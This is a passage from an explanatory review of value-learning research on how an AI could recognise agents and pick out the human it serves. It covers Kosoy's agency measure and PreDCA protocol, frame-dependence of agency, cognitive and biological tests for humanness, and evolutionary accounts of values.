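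Here $U$ is a candidate utility function for the system. $M$ is a programming language that represents the system's prior, which is what it expects the world to be like before it has seen anything. Worlds with shorter programs in $M$ count as more likely. $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{M}[U]$ is the average utility that the policy $\pi$ would achieve in worlds drawn from that prior. The minimum selects the shortest policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$, and $K(\pi')$ is its description length. The formula then subtracts $K(U,M)$, the description length of the goal and the prior together. The supremum (in effect, the maximum) gives the system the score of its most favourable interpretation.

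A system therefore scores high only if its goal is easy to state and its performance is hard to match. Kosoy also defines a variant that replaces the length of the shortest adequate policy with the rarity of adequate policies. As a simplified example, which ignores the extra weight the variant gives to simple policies, suppose a system makes ten yes-or-no choices. Of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible policies, only one achieves some goal as well as the system does. That rarity is worth $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. If the goal and the prior take 4 bits to describe, the system scores $10 - 4 = 6$.

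One could also assign the system the goal of making exactly these ten choices. Only one policy in 1,024 achieves that goal, so the performance again counts for 10 bits. But describing the goal means listing all ten choices, which takes about 10 bits, so the score is about 0. Subtracting the length of the goal's description therefore rules out the contrived goals that make everything look like an agent. A system that chooses at random has a policy with a long description, but usually no short goal explains it. Kosoy conjectures that such systems have low scores on average.

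Simple behaviour cannot score highly either. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so the shortest adequate policy is never longer than $\pi$ and the score cannot go much above $K(\pi)$. This seems right for thermostats, but it is a problem for powerful optimisers, because a program that explicitly searches for the best plan can be very short, as a reader of Kosoy's proposal pointed out. The goal plus a few lines of search code would match a superb planner, and subtracting the length of the goal leaves only those few lines. Orseau and colleagues found the same problem in their universal version, where a short planner allows any agent to be described as a device. Kosoy agrees with the objection, regards the formula as a toy model, and expects a realistic version to count computing time as well as length.

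### The failed uniqueness conjecture

Finding an agent is of little use to a value learner unless the AI can also tell what it wants. Kosoy hoped that ideal agents, at least, would reveal this. Suppose that the prior is known, and that the same policy is the best possible one for two computable utility functions $u$ and $v$. Kosoy conjectured that the functions must then agree locally, in the sense that around any possible history there are numbers $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$ such that

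$$u = \alpha v + \beta.$$

Such a difference would be harmless, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The conjecture was plausible because an optimal agent weighs gambles as well as certain outcomes. Cubing every score, for example, would keep the outcomes in the same order but could change which gamble is best on average.

Readers found counterexamples. One reader asked whether anything would change for a Go program if some strange board position were worth −1.01 instead of −1. A policy that never goes near the position would still be optimal. Kosoy agreed and gave a simpler case, in which a utility function has scores from 0 to 1 and its optimal policy never takes a certain action. Setting the score of everything that follows that action to 0 leaves the policy optimal but changes the utility function by more than a rescaling.

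Another reader constructed two functions that disagree along the path the policy does take. Both give higher scores to longer unbroken runs of one action and one observation, but their scores rise at different rates. For example, the scores for a run of length $n$ could be $1 - 2^{-n}$ and $1 - 3^{-n}$, since no single choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ converts one into the other for all long runs. Under mild assumptions about the prior, repeating the action forever is optimal for both. The reader conceded that this policy is too simple to count as much of an agent, so a condition requiring a high agency score would exclude it. Kosoy now says the conjecture is false in its original form but thinks other versions may be true.

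The first counterexample matters in practice. Suppose Ana never goes into a certain casino. Her behaviour is the same whether an evening there would bore her slightly or ruin her life. An AI that can bring about situations she has always avoided needs to know which is true, and even a perfect record of ideal choices would not contain the answer. People's choices are far from ideal, which makes it even harder to infer their preferences from their behaviour.

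### Four test cases

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether thermostats are agents. McGregor and colleagues note that some authors count them as agents, along with guided torpedoes, while others hold that they only behave like agents in certain respects. Formal tests also give different results. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Kosoy's measure scores it near zero because its whole policy takes so little to describe.

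Under the causal test, whether something is an agent can depend on whether the process that created it is counted as part of the system. Suppose someone rewires the heater in Ana's flat so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple systems often get much of their apparent purpose from whatever created them. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not.

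Ana's dog would easily pass all three tests. It finds its way to the bowl from any room, and if Ana starts rewarding it for sitting instead of barking, it will learn to sit. It would be hard to write a short program that stayed fed and safe as well as the dog does. The dog is an agent, so this result is correct, but the AI still has to tell the dog apart from Ana. Ranking the two by degree of agency would not help, because the dog, like the thermostat, may pursue its goals more consistently than Ana pursues hers. The chatbot may pass as well. If it reads in a message that an action now has a different effect and changes its plan accordingly, it has adapted in the way Kenton and colleagues require, even though its training is over.

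The bakery that sells the doughnuts is a company, and companies are close to the economist's ideal of an agent. It adjusts its prices in response to its customers, and "maximise profit" is a much shorter explanation of its behaviour than an account of everything its staff do. Whether the company or its managers are the agent depends on the level of description. An AI that models only prices and profits will find one agent, but one that models each manager's decisions and salary will find several. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in machine learning. A common kind of learning system has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how well they will turn out. A detailed causal model of this system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and both are accurate. An AI that served every agent it found would fail Ana, because it would weigh the bakery's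 interest in selling doughnuts against her interest in her health.

Natural selection passes the causal test if we treat the traits of each generation as actions and reproduction as the goal, because selection then adapts to the effects of its actions. If soot darkens the trees in a forest so that birds spot pale moths more easily, later generations of moths will be darker. If the soot had made dark moths easier to spot, later generations would have been paler. The thermostat passes the test in much the same way when it is considered together with its designers. Explaining selection as a device still seems better. The rule "copy whatever reproduces, with small random errors" is short, and it also predicts that selection will miss designs that a planner looking ahead would find. Selection also scores low on Kosoy's measure because the rule is so short, but this is weak evidence that selection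 is not an agent, since the measure also gives low scores to short programs that plan brilliantly.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

The bakery example shows that two accurate descriptions of the same events can contain different agents. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency always depends on the observer's choices. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can establish each of these four properties only by making a choice that is in some way arbitrary, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

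An agent's boundary can depend on what the agent is doing. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the person's activity. The source of an action depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a working thermostat adapts depends on which changes count, because its output changes when the temperature falls but the rule it follows stays the same.

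The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's standard of usefulness could guide the choice, so that observers would prefer whichever frame predicts or explains best.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by examining a measure from MacDermott and colleagues. The measure counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises some utility function. A stone that "craves" cheese can do no better than stay still, but the measure correctly gives it no credit for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard then imagine a mouse near a black hole, where every path leads into the hole. They argue that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on what the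 modeller means by affecting the outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that an agent's behavior may not show what its goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or secure the cheese for later. All of these goals predict the same run. There is also a practical difficulty when agents interact. Two mice that each try to anticipate the other create a loop in the causal model, and the computation needed to resolve it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system and cannot reveal an objective property of the system.

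They think that looking inside the system does not avoid the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that a goal leaves no unique trace, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it used raw weights and two artificial tasks. A better way of reading the weights might have succeeded, and they acknowledge that the classifier's own limitations could explain the result.

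These arguments do not make agency a matter of taste. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to several stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, but it denies that this makes agency an "arbitrary observer effect". Once the choices are explicit, researchers can compare different systems under the same ones. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but anyone who fixes the frame can measure which of two trains is faster. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if their users state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

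Some of the dependence is also limited. Changing the programming language alters every description length, but it changes Kosoy's score by no more than a constant. That constant could decide whether a thermostat counts as an agent, but it would make little difference for a system with a very high score. In the comparison of agents and devices, the observer's initial bias also matters less as the record of behaviour grows.

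No such limit applies to the choice of boundary, but a value learner has to make that choice. If the AI draws the boundary around Ana's body, her chatbot is part of her surroundings. If the boundary includes everything that acts on her behalf, the chatbot is part of her, and each invitation it accepts is her decision. Ana alone and Ana with her chatbot both adapt to the effects of their actions, and both have goals that help to predict what they do. A measure of agency could therefore give both high scores, which would not determine which one the AI should serve.

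## Recognising humans by their biology and their cognitive limits

A measure of agency would let the AI in Ana's flat identify Ana, her dog, the bakery and perhaps the chatbot as agents. To serve Ana, the AI also needs a feature that distinguishes people from the other agents. One candidate is the limits on human thinking, since people have characteristic ways of forgetting, tiring and planning only a few steps ahead. Another is biology, because humans share a genome, a line of descent and a kind of brain.

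### Sorting agents by their limits

Kosoy's protocol for finding the user needs a way to recognise humans, and she suggests a rough classifier with three labels. It should classify humans as benign, and animals or older machines that played some part in the AI's past as irrelevant. The third label, malign, is for agents that might be simulating the AI's surroundings to mislead it. The classifier would use each agent's agency score and the computing resources behind its behaviour, and would compare the agent with a very rough model of humans drawn from neuroscience.

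This should work at the extremes, because anything able to simulate Ana's whole flat has far more computing power than a person. Agents with computing power closer to a human's are harder to classify. Kosoy admits that she has no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it requires knowledge from outside computer science.

A three-year-old may fall below whatever range of cognitive ability the designers choose. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task called Less Is More, in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. In the 1990s, the psychologists Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson found that chimpanzees make the same mistake, although they did much better when numerals replaced the treats. A threshold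 low enough to include the child on this test would also include the chimpanzee. The classifier could instead use how agents develop, because the child will soon outgrow the mistake, but it would then have to classify her partly by abilities she doesn't have yet.

Suppose Ana's grandfather has dementia. Ten years ago his cognitive performance was well within the human range, but now he forgets a question before he can answer it. A classifier that scored him afresh each week would eventually stop classifying him as human. The neuroscience model could do better, because damage to particular parts of the brain causes recognisable patterns of error. It could then treat his lapses as evidence that he has a human brain with a disease.

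A calculator, by contrast, increases what Ana can compute. On her own she needs a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers, but with the calculator she can multiply eight-digit numbers in seconds. Kosoy's framework can represent this because it describes an agent as a policy with access to a separate computer, which she calls the envelope, and counts that computer's power as another characteristic of the agent. It also requires that the computations an observer attributes to the agent actually take place somewhere. The AI could therefore describe Ana with a calculator as the same person with a more powerful computer. But if the calculator is part of her envelope, the chatbot that drafts her messages might be too, and the AI must again decide what counts as part of Ana.

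### Machines that share human errors

Language models learn from human writing and pick up human mistakes from it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, deliberately strengthened this tendency. They further trained a Meta language model on the records of 160 psychological experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. It also still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

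Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, found that Centaur lacked human limits on memory and reaction time. It could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people usually manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, it could be made to respond in one millisecond, which is faster than any nervous system can. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when it is given that person's actual choices up to then. When it has to generate a whole run of choices by itself, its behaviour differs systematically from people's.

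For a classifier, the errors that Centaur copies well are almost worthless as evidence. Suppose that 60% of people fall for some trick question and 57% of a model's answers do. Seeing the mistake once multiplies the odds that a person is answering by

$$\frac{0.60}{0.57} \approx 1.05.$$

Twenty independent mistakes of this kind multiply the odds by less than three. A single recall of 256 digits is enough to identify a machine, provided the respondent has no notepad. If Ana could write the digits down, she would be mistaken for a machine. An engineer could also make the machine seem human by having it forget everything after the seventh digit and wait before replying. Cognitive limits are therefore useful for identifying humans only while nobody has a reason to fake them, and the makers of a companionable chatbot may well have one.

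### Genome, ancestry and brain structure

A biological test does not measure performance, so it avoids the problems posed by the calculator and the imitator. Its other problems depend on which part of biology it uses.

| | Human genome | Human ancestry | Human brain structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather with dementia | Yes | Yes | Damaged but recognisable |
| Chimpanzee | No, but close | No, unless the line starts too early | Similar in outline |
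| Sample of Ana's blood | Yes | Yes, its cells descend from hers | No |
| Chatbot that imitates Ana | No | No | No |
| Emulation of Ana's brain | No | Disputed | Yes, if the pattern counts without the tissue |

The genome has one advantage for a system whose world model keeps changing. DNA is a molecule, so an AI that comes to model the world in terms of atoms can still specify what it is looking for. This addresses the difficulty Soares raised about the label on the operator. The human genome has about three billion letters, and any two people share about 99.9% of them. But trillions of cells in Ana's body carry her genome, as do the roots of the hairs in her comb, so the AI would need a further rule for getting from cells to a person. Identical twins also have nearly the same genome, so a genetic test could confirm that Ana is human and still confuse her with her twin sister.

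A seemingly simpler way to identify humans is by ancestry, since a child of humans is human. This rule needs a starting group, but there was no first generation of humans born to non-human mothers. The designers could instead start with the people alive a few thousand years ago and count all their descendants as human, which would cover everyone alive today. The AI would still have to infer who descends from whom, because it cannot observe the past directly.

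Brain structure is the biological feature most relevant to a value learner, because preferences come from the brain. A test based on it would need fairly specific neuroscience. Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less blank and fills up during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify, including those for hunger and pain. A test that relied on the layout of the cortex might fail for some people, because the brains of people born blind develop dramatically different functional areas (Turner 2022, *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*). The steering subsystem should vary less from person to person, but other mammals also have one, so its presence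 alone would not identify a human.

### Dearnaley's evolutionary definition

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley (2025) uses evolution to decide both whose values count and what those values are. He first complains that nobody has told value learners what "human values" means. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to who they wish to be, and would act on the wishes that converge. Dearnaley doubts that anyone can tell whether the process converges, or whether it has only one possible result.

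He proposes that human values are evolved adaptations for preferring some outcomes over others. Some serve a person and her relatives, and others are compromises that let groups cooperate. For example, someone may want all the money in every bank in town while accepting that most of it belongs to other people.

These adaptations do not add up to a utility function. They rank some outcomes and leave others unranked, which mathematicians call a partial ordering. If $x \succ y$ means that evolved intuitions clearly favour $x$ over $y$, a utility function $u$ is compatible with them when

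$$x \succ y \;\Rightarrow\; u(x) > u(y).$$

Nearly everyone would rank human extinction below both a society that puts individual freedom first and one that puts group loyalty first, but their intuitions may not rank the two societies against each other. Scores of 10 for the freedom-first society, 8 for the loyalty-first society and 0 for extinction are then compatible with those intuitions, and so are 8, 10 and 0. Scores of 10, 0 and 8 are not, because they place extinction above the loyalty-first society. Dearnaley asks only that an AI use one of the compatible functions, and regards the choice among them as a matter of design.

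The theory can also help explain human mistakes. Human preferences evolved among hunter-gatherers in Africa, and evolutionary psychologists use the term "mismatch" for cases where an old adaptation works badly in a new environment. Dearnaley's main example is the taste for sugar and fat. The theory would give Ana's AI a reason to treat her doughnut habit as an adaptation that has stopped working, which it could not learn from her purchase records alone.

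Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer what the AI should do about a mismatch. The AI could respect Ana's craving, serve the preferences she would have if evolution had adapted her appetite to a world with bakeries, or invent a better appetite-suppressing drug. He looks instead at how societies behave. They leave people alone when little is at stake, and use warning labels and social pressure when the risks grow. He argues that most people want this because they like sugar but would prefer not to die from eating it. He therefore brings back a limited form of CEV, in which the AI discusses with people what they would want on reflection and extrapolates their preferences only to a limited extent.

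Dearnaley decides whether something counts as one of us by whether evolution produced its motives. He compares an AI to a beaver's dam, which natural selection shapes for the beaver's benefit and which has no interests of its own. Ana's chatbot therefore does not count, however human it seems. He notes that a language model that has only been pretrained can play characters who cling to life, but he attributes the evolved instinct to the people whose writing it learned from. An emulation of Ana would count, even without DNA, because evolution shaped the motives it inherited. Machines that evolve in the physical world and have their own niche would also count, though he thinks nobody should create them. Ana's dog partly counts, as a member of the society, so an AI that followed this definition would have to give the dog's interests some weight.

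In one of several objections to Dearnaley's proposal, a commenter argued that human values conflict, and that people split about evenly in politics on the questions they cannot settle individually. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values that the great majority share. He also left open what to do if 2 to 4% of people turned out to have genes for different values.

The same critic argued that evolved values favour one's own tribe and that concern for all humanity is a late and strange development. Dearnaley answered that in a connected world of eight billion people, some of them with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the species as the tribe. That is sensible, but people reach this conclusion by reflecting on their situation, and it goes against their evolved preference. Another commenter had already noticed how heavily the proposal relies on reflection, and said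 that it continues CEV more than it replaces it. Dearnaley largely agreed and admitted that his title oversimplified.

The longest exchange was about whether the definition tacitly assumes a moral view. Dearnaley calls it a "category error" to give moral weight to constructed minds, and presents this as practical advice for readers who want humanity to survive. His critic replied that the suffering of a sentient being matters whatever evolution favours, and that people can care about it without having to accept the risk of extinction. Evolutionary theory can explain why people feel concern for some beings more readily than others, but an AI's designers cannot decide whose preferences to leave out from that theory alone.

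Dearnaley defines the thing his AIs should study, but he does not claim that the science is ready. Much of the field consists of plausible stories that researchers have found easier to invent than to test, and his AIs would have to come close to completing the science.

### Values shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look further back in evolution than the hunter-gatherers. They draw on affective neuroscience, which studies the emotional systems that mammals share, such as those for fear, care and play. They describe human values as a combination of these mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. The mammalian values would help an AI rule out the thermostat and the chatbot, but not the dog or the chimpanzee. To distinguish Ana from those two animals, the AI would have to rely on human cognition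 and on social and cultural development, which are harder to describe in terms of neurons.

Sotala's account explains how old rewards could turn into a person's particular values. An animal cannot observe its own evolutionary fitness, so it cannot pursue fitness directly. What it can have is a reward function that makes useful things feel good. Following work by Satinder Singh and colleagues, Sotala describes the best such function as

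$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim E}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $e$ is an environment drawn from the range $E$ in which the animals live, $h$ is the life history of an animal with reward function $r$ in that environment, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. Natural selection should favour reward functions close to $r^*$. A reward for sweetness tends to increase fitness if most environments contain ripe fruit and few contain processed sweets.

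The brain then learns which situations tend to lead to reward, and groups similar ones under a concept. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts of this kind. The good or bad feeling attached to a concept, which psychologists call affect, would record at least part of its worth. If being healthy has led to enough good experiences, Ana may come to value health for its own sake.

This gives a value learner something to look for besides choices. Wanting a thing and liking it depend on distinct brain processes, and an experimenter can suppress one without the other. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they start to want it even before tasting it in that state. Sotala gives more weight to liking because he thinks wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. If Ana no longer enjoys doughnuts but still can't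 resist buying them, his value learner would give those purchases less weight.

Sotala would have the AI first find out what rewards a particular person, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how she would rank new situations. Where her feelings conflict, the AI could imitate the way people think about a dilemma until one side feels right. He points out that the answer might depend on which dilemma she considers first.

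Sotala acknowledges that the theory does not yet make new predictions, and that the brain may contain several reward-learning systems rather than the one it describes. The theory also does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, for example by buying doughnuts when they want to stop. It has a further weakness as a way of recognising humans, because learned value functions are not unique to animals. Sotala cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games and came to represent situations of similar value in similar ways. The AI would have to tell animals from such programs by their feelings, which it would need a way to detect.

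### Evolution as a reason for doubt

Some philosophers regard the evolutionary origin of a value as a reason to distrust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave him a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but he has lost his reason for holding it. Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill. They conclude that people's values lack justification because selection shaped those values and does not track moral truth. Some versions of the argument apply to every moral value, and others only to a few, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution, or favouring one's own species.

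These arguments bear directly on who counts, though Dale and Saad stress that they are very controversial. Dale and Saad suggest that if people are inclined to ignore the preferences of digital minds because their ancestors only ever had other living things to cooperate with, this origin might undermine the case for excluding those preferences. Dearnaley draws the opposite conclusion from nearly the same history. He argues that the human habit of extending fairness to intelligent beings evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, so applying it to constructed ones is a mistake.

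The disagreement depends partly on whether there is any moral truth that evolved attitudes could fail to match. Dearnaley thinks there is none apart from human attitudes, which seems to protect his definition from the objection. Dale and Saad argue that this protection is incomplete. Even if what is right is whatever attitudes people would settle on after fully informed reflection, they would be reflecting on facts about evolution too, and might give up some of their convictions as a result.

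Even if an AI used inverse reinforcement learning to recover Ana's values perfectly, it might abandon them if it later read the same debunking arguments. Training it to respond well is difficult because experts disagree about what a good response would be, so there is no agreed set of examples to train on. Dale and Saad would prefer an AI that changes its values too rarely to one that changes them too often, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, whereas a justified change would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

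They propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that convinced only one member would usually lead to inaction, which people could correct later. They offer this as a sketch to be tested, and accept that it is unsuitable for combat or motorway driving, where doing nothing can be the worst choice.

### How animals recognise their own kind

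Social animals face a version of the value learner's problem, since they must recognise their own species without a definition of it. Goslings do this by imprinting. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and follows it from then on. If the mother is absent, the gosling may imprint on a boot or a box.

Byrnes sketches a mechanism that would produce this behaviour in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025). The gosling's brain contains a simple built-in detector for anything roughly like a mother. During the critical period, this detector supplies labels for a second recogniser, which learns the details of whatever is in view. The learning then stops, and the gosling can recognise its mother precisely, even though the built-in detector could not distinguish her from a boot.

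Byrnes thinks human social instincts begin in a similar way. People react from birth to faces, voices and ways of moving, and he proposes that these reactions all switch on a single signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). Learning then links the flag to richer concepts, so it also switches on when Ana thinks about an absent friend. Byrnes is confident about the built-in detectors and this kind of learning, but less confident about his account of how they lead to compassion or spite.

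According to Turner, the built-in part has to be crude because the genome cannot encode where a concept will end up in the brain. Before training, engineers who want an AI to value trees cannot write code that will find the concept of a tree inside the finished network. By the same reasoning, the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts about one's family and rewards them. It can only use signals whose location is predictable, such as those from the retina, which would be enough for a detector of cute faces.

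Turner argues that a circuit could not reliably find the concept of a person by checking the same place in every brain, because the brains of people born blind have a different layout. The circuit would miss the concept in these people, and they would lack whatever concern for others depended on it. He put the chance that evolution had solved this problem some other way below 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

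Several readers thought Turner had underrated what the genome can do. One argued that imprinting is the solution, because a crude detector only has to single out the right concept while that concept is forming. Another pointed out that animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and that the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from the older ones. Turner answered that imprinting uses direct sensory cues, which the genome could always access. Both sides accept an explanation that starts with crude detectors and adds learning, but they disagree about how many human concerns it can explain.

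*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people, to criticise the wider theory that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. Such evidence can show that genes affect what people value but not how, since a gene that made faces more rewarding to a baby would affect what people value without encoding the concept of a person.

If Turner is right, people come to care about one another without an exact inborn definition of a person, so an AI might also be able to start with a rough detector like the one Linsefors proposed. But cuckoos are a reason for caution. A cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the chick pushes the other eggs out. Many host birds learn what their own eggs look like and throw out odd ones, yet they keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown several times larger than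 they are.

The biologist Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in 1993. A warbler that learns its eggs from its first clutch will normally see its own eggs there, even if one of them is a cuckoo's. If it learned its chicks in the same way and a cuckoo had taken over the first nest, the only chick it saw would be the cuckoo. It would then reject its own young for the rest of its life. Suppose cuckoos take over one nest in five and a warbler breeds five times. A bird that feeds every chick raises four broods of its own on average. A bird that learns from its first brood raises

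$$0.8 \times (1 + 4 \times 0.8) = 3.36.$$

This ignores the effort it saves by refusing later cuckoos, but learning could easily be the worse policy. An AI that fixed its idea of Ana during its first week would run a similar risk if her chatbot was answering her messages that week. The warbler avoids the danger by feeding whatever is in its nest, regardless of what it looks like.

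## Identifying humans by their causal connection to the AI

A value learner could identify a person, Ana, by her role in its own history. She may be the person who set the AI up, or the one who reads what it writes and answers it. Because this definition doesn't depend on her face, genes or habits of thought, it can distinguish her from her identical twin, which a genetic test can't do, and it would also apply to an emulation of her. Its weakness is that an impostor could be mistaken for Ana by taking over her role, much as a warbler accepts a cuckoo chick because it is in the nest.

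Kosoy's protocol is a detailed attempt at such a definition. She called the 2022 version PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing.

### The protocol step by step

The AI begins with a large set of hypotheses about the universe and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For each hypothesis, it first works out which programs the universe is running, using the bridge transform, the central tool of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* by Kosoy and Alexander Appel. People count as programs here because they take in sensations and respond with actions.

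On this account, a program is running if the world would look different had the program given a different result. Ana's calculator runs the program for 7 × 9 because its display would look different if the answer were 64. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) defines this precisely. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all conceivable combinations of computation results, including wrong ones. Each physical history is compatible with some subset $\alpha \subseteq \Gamma$. A computation runs in that history if every member of $\alpha$ gives the same result for it.

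Suppose there are only two computations, each of which returns 0 or 1, so that $\Gamma = \{00, 01, 10, 11\}$. If a display shows that the first returned 1, and nothing in the world depends on the second, then

$$\alpha = \{10,\ 11\}.$$

The first computation is running because both members agree about it, and the second isn't because they disagree. Similarly, the program for Ana is running in her flat, because there would be no doughnuts on the table if that program responded differently to the smell of a bakery.

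The AI then applies Kosoy's agency measure to the programs it has found. This excludes the photograph and the thermostat, and yields a utility function that explains each remaining agent's behaviour.

Next, the AI looks for its precursors among these agents. Write $G$ for the AI, $H$ for another agent and $\Theta$ for the hypothesis. $H$ is a precursor of $G$ if there is a policy $\sigma$ for which

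$$\Theta \text{ with } H \text{ following } \sigma \;\Rightarrow\; G \text{ never runs}.$$

The engineer who pressed the start button is a precursor, since she could have gone home instead. Ana's dog is also a precursor, since it could have gnawed through the power cable on the morning of the launch. Intelligent aliens on a distant planet would be precursors too if they could have invaded Earth long ago. The definition depends only on what an agent could have done, not on whether it wanted an AI or knew what one is.

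The definition can miss even the most obvious creator. If a hypothesis treats it as settled that the engineer presses the button, then supposing she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the framework gives no usable answer. Kosoy suggests also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's action open and are not much longer to describe.

An agent whose existence depends on the AI's actions can never count as a precursor. Like Hibbard's fixed list, this rule stops the AI from creating easily satisfied beings and then serving them.

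The classifier then sorts the precursors, and the AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign one, because that precursor might be simulating the AI's whole world. The classifier should label the dog irrelevant, but the aliens are harder to classify. If they exist, the true hypothesis includes them, and labelling them malign would make the AI discard it. The classifier would have to distinguish aliens who merely live far away from aliens who run simulations.

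Finally, the AI serves a combination of the utility functions of the human precursors. Kosoy considers rescaling and combining the functions from different hypotheses, or letting each hypothesis vote on the AI's policy with a weight equal to its probability.

### Picking out the user

Under this version, the AI would serve many people besides Ana. Almost any human who lived before the AI could have done something to prevent its creation, so a grocery AI would have to weigh the wishes of the engineer's great-grandparents. Kosoy therefore added a test to identify the user, based on how strongly and how quickly two agents affect each other.

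To measure the strength, imagine that the AI acts at random and ask how much another agent's observations reveal about the action. The standard measure is mutual information,

$$I(A;O) = \sum_{a,o} p(a,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,o)}{p(a)\,p(o)},$$

where $A$ is the AI's action and $O$ is what the other agent observes. If the AI displays one of eight symbols and Ana reads the screen, she receives $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Her dog notices only whether the screen is bright or dark. If four of the symbols are bright, it receives 1 bit. A neighbour behind a wall receives none.

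As a first approximation, Kosoy takes the user to be the precursor whose response to the AI's actions reaches it soonest, which rules out most of the other precursors. Ana can read a question and type a reply within ten seconds. A response from aliens four light-years away would take at least eight years to arrive. Engineers and great-grandparents who died before the AI started cannot respond at all.

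This approximation can fail because the dog may bark at a beep before Ana finishes reading. Kosoy refines it by setting a time limit that only the user should meet, then choosing the agent with the most mutual information in both directions. Ana sees every character on the screen, while the AI sees only part of what she does, since no camera records all the signals in her nerves.

In the ideal setting that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes, the AI starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it outputs, while a camera shows it much of what the user does. This creates a short, tight causal loop that the AI shares with no other agent during its early history. The designers must ensure that nothing else in the room counts as an agent. Kosoy warns that they otherwise risk an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a teleporter merges a scientist with an insect.

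The dog therefore has to be kept outside. The chatbot is a bigger threat to the test because it reads text perfectly, replies in a fraction of a second, and the AI receives every character it sends. If it were connected from the start, it could easily form a tighter causal loop with the AI than Ana does. The test identifies Ana only if someone has kept the chatbot out of the AI's first conversations.

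### Imitating a person, but better

The 2023 article renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. Superimitating someone means taking that person's policy and pursuing the same goals significantly better. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning aims only to match the person, or to improve on them by removing noise from their choices.

An agent is a program in this framework, so when the AI finds Ana, it gets her entire policy, including how she would act in situations she never encounters. Several programs may behave identically, and Kosoy would probably choose among them by description length.

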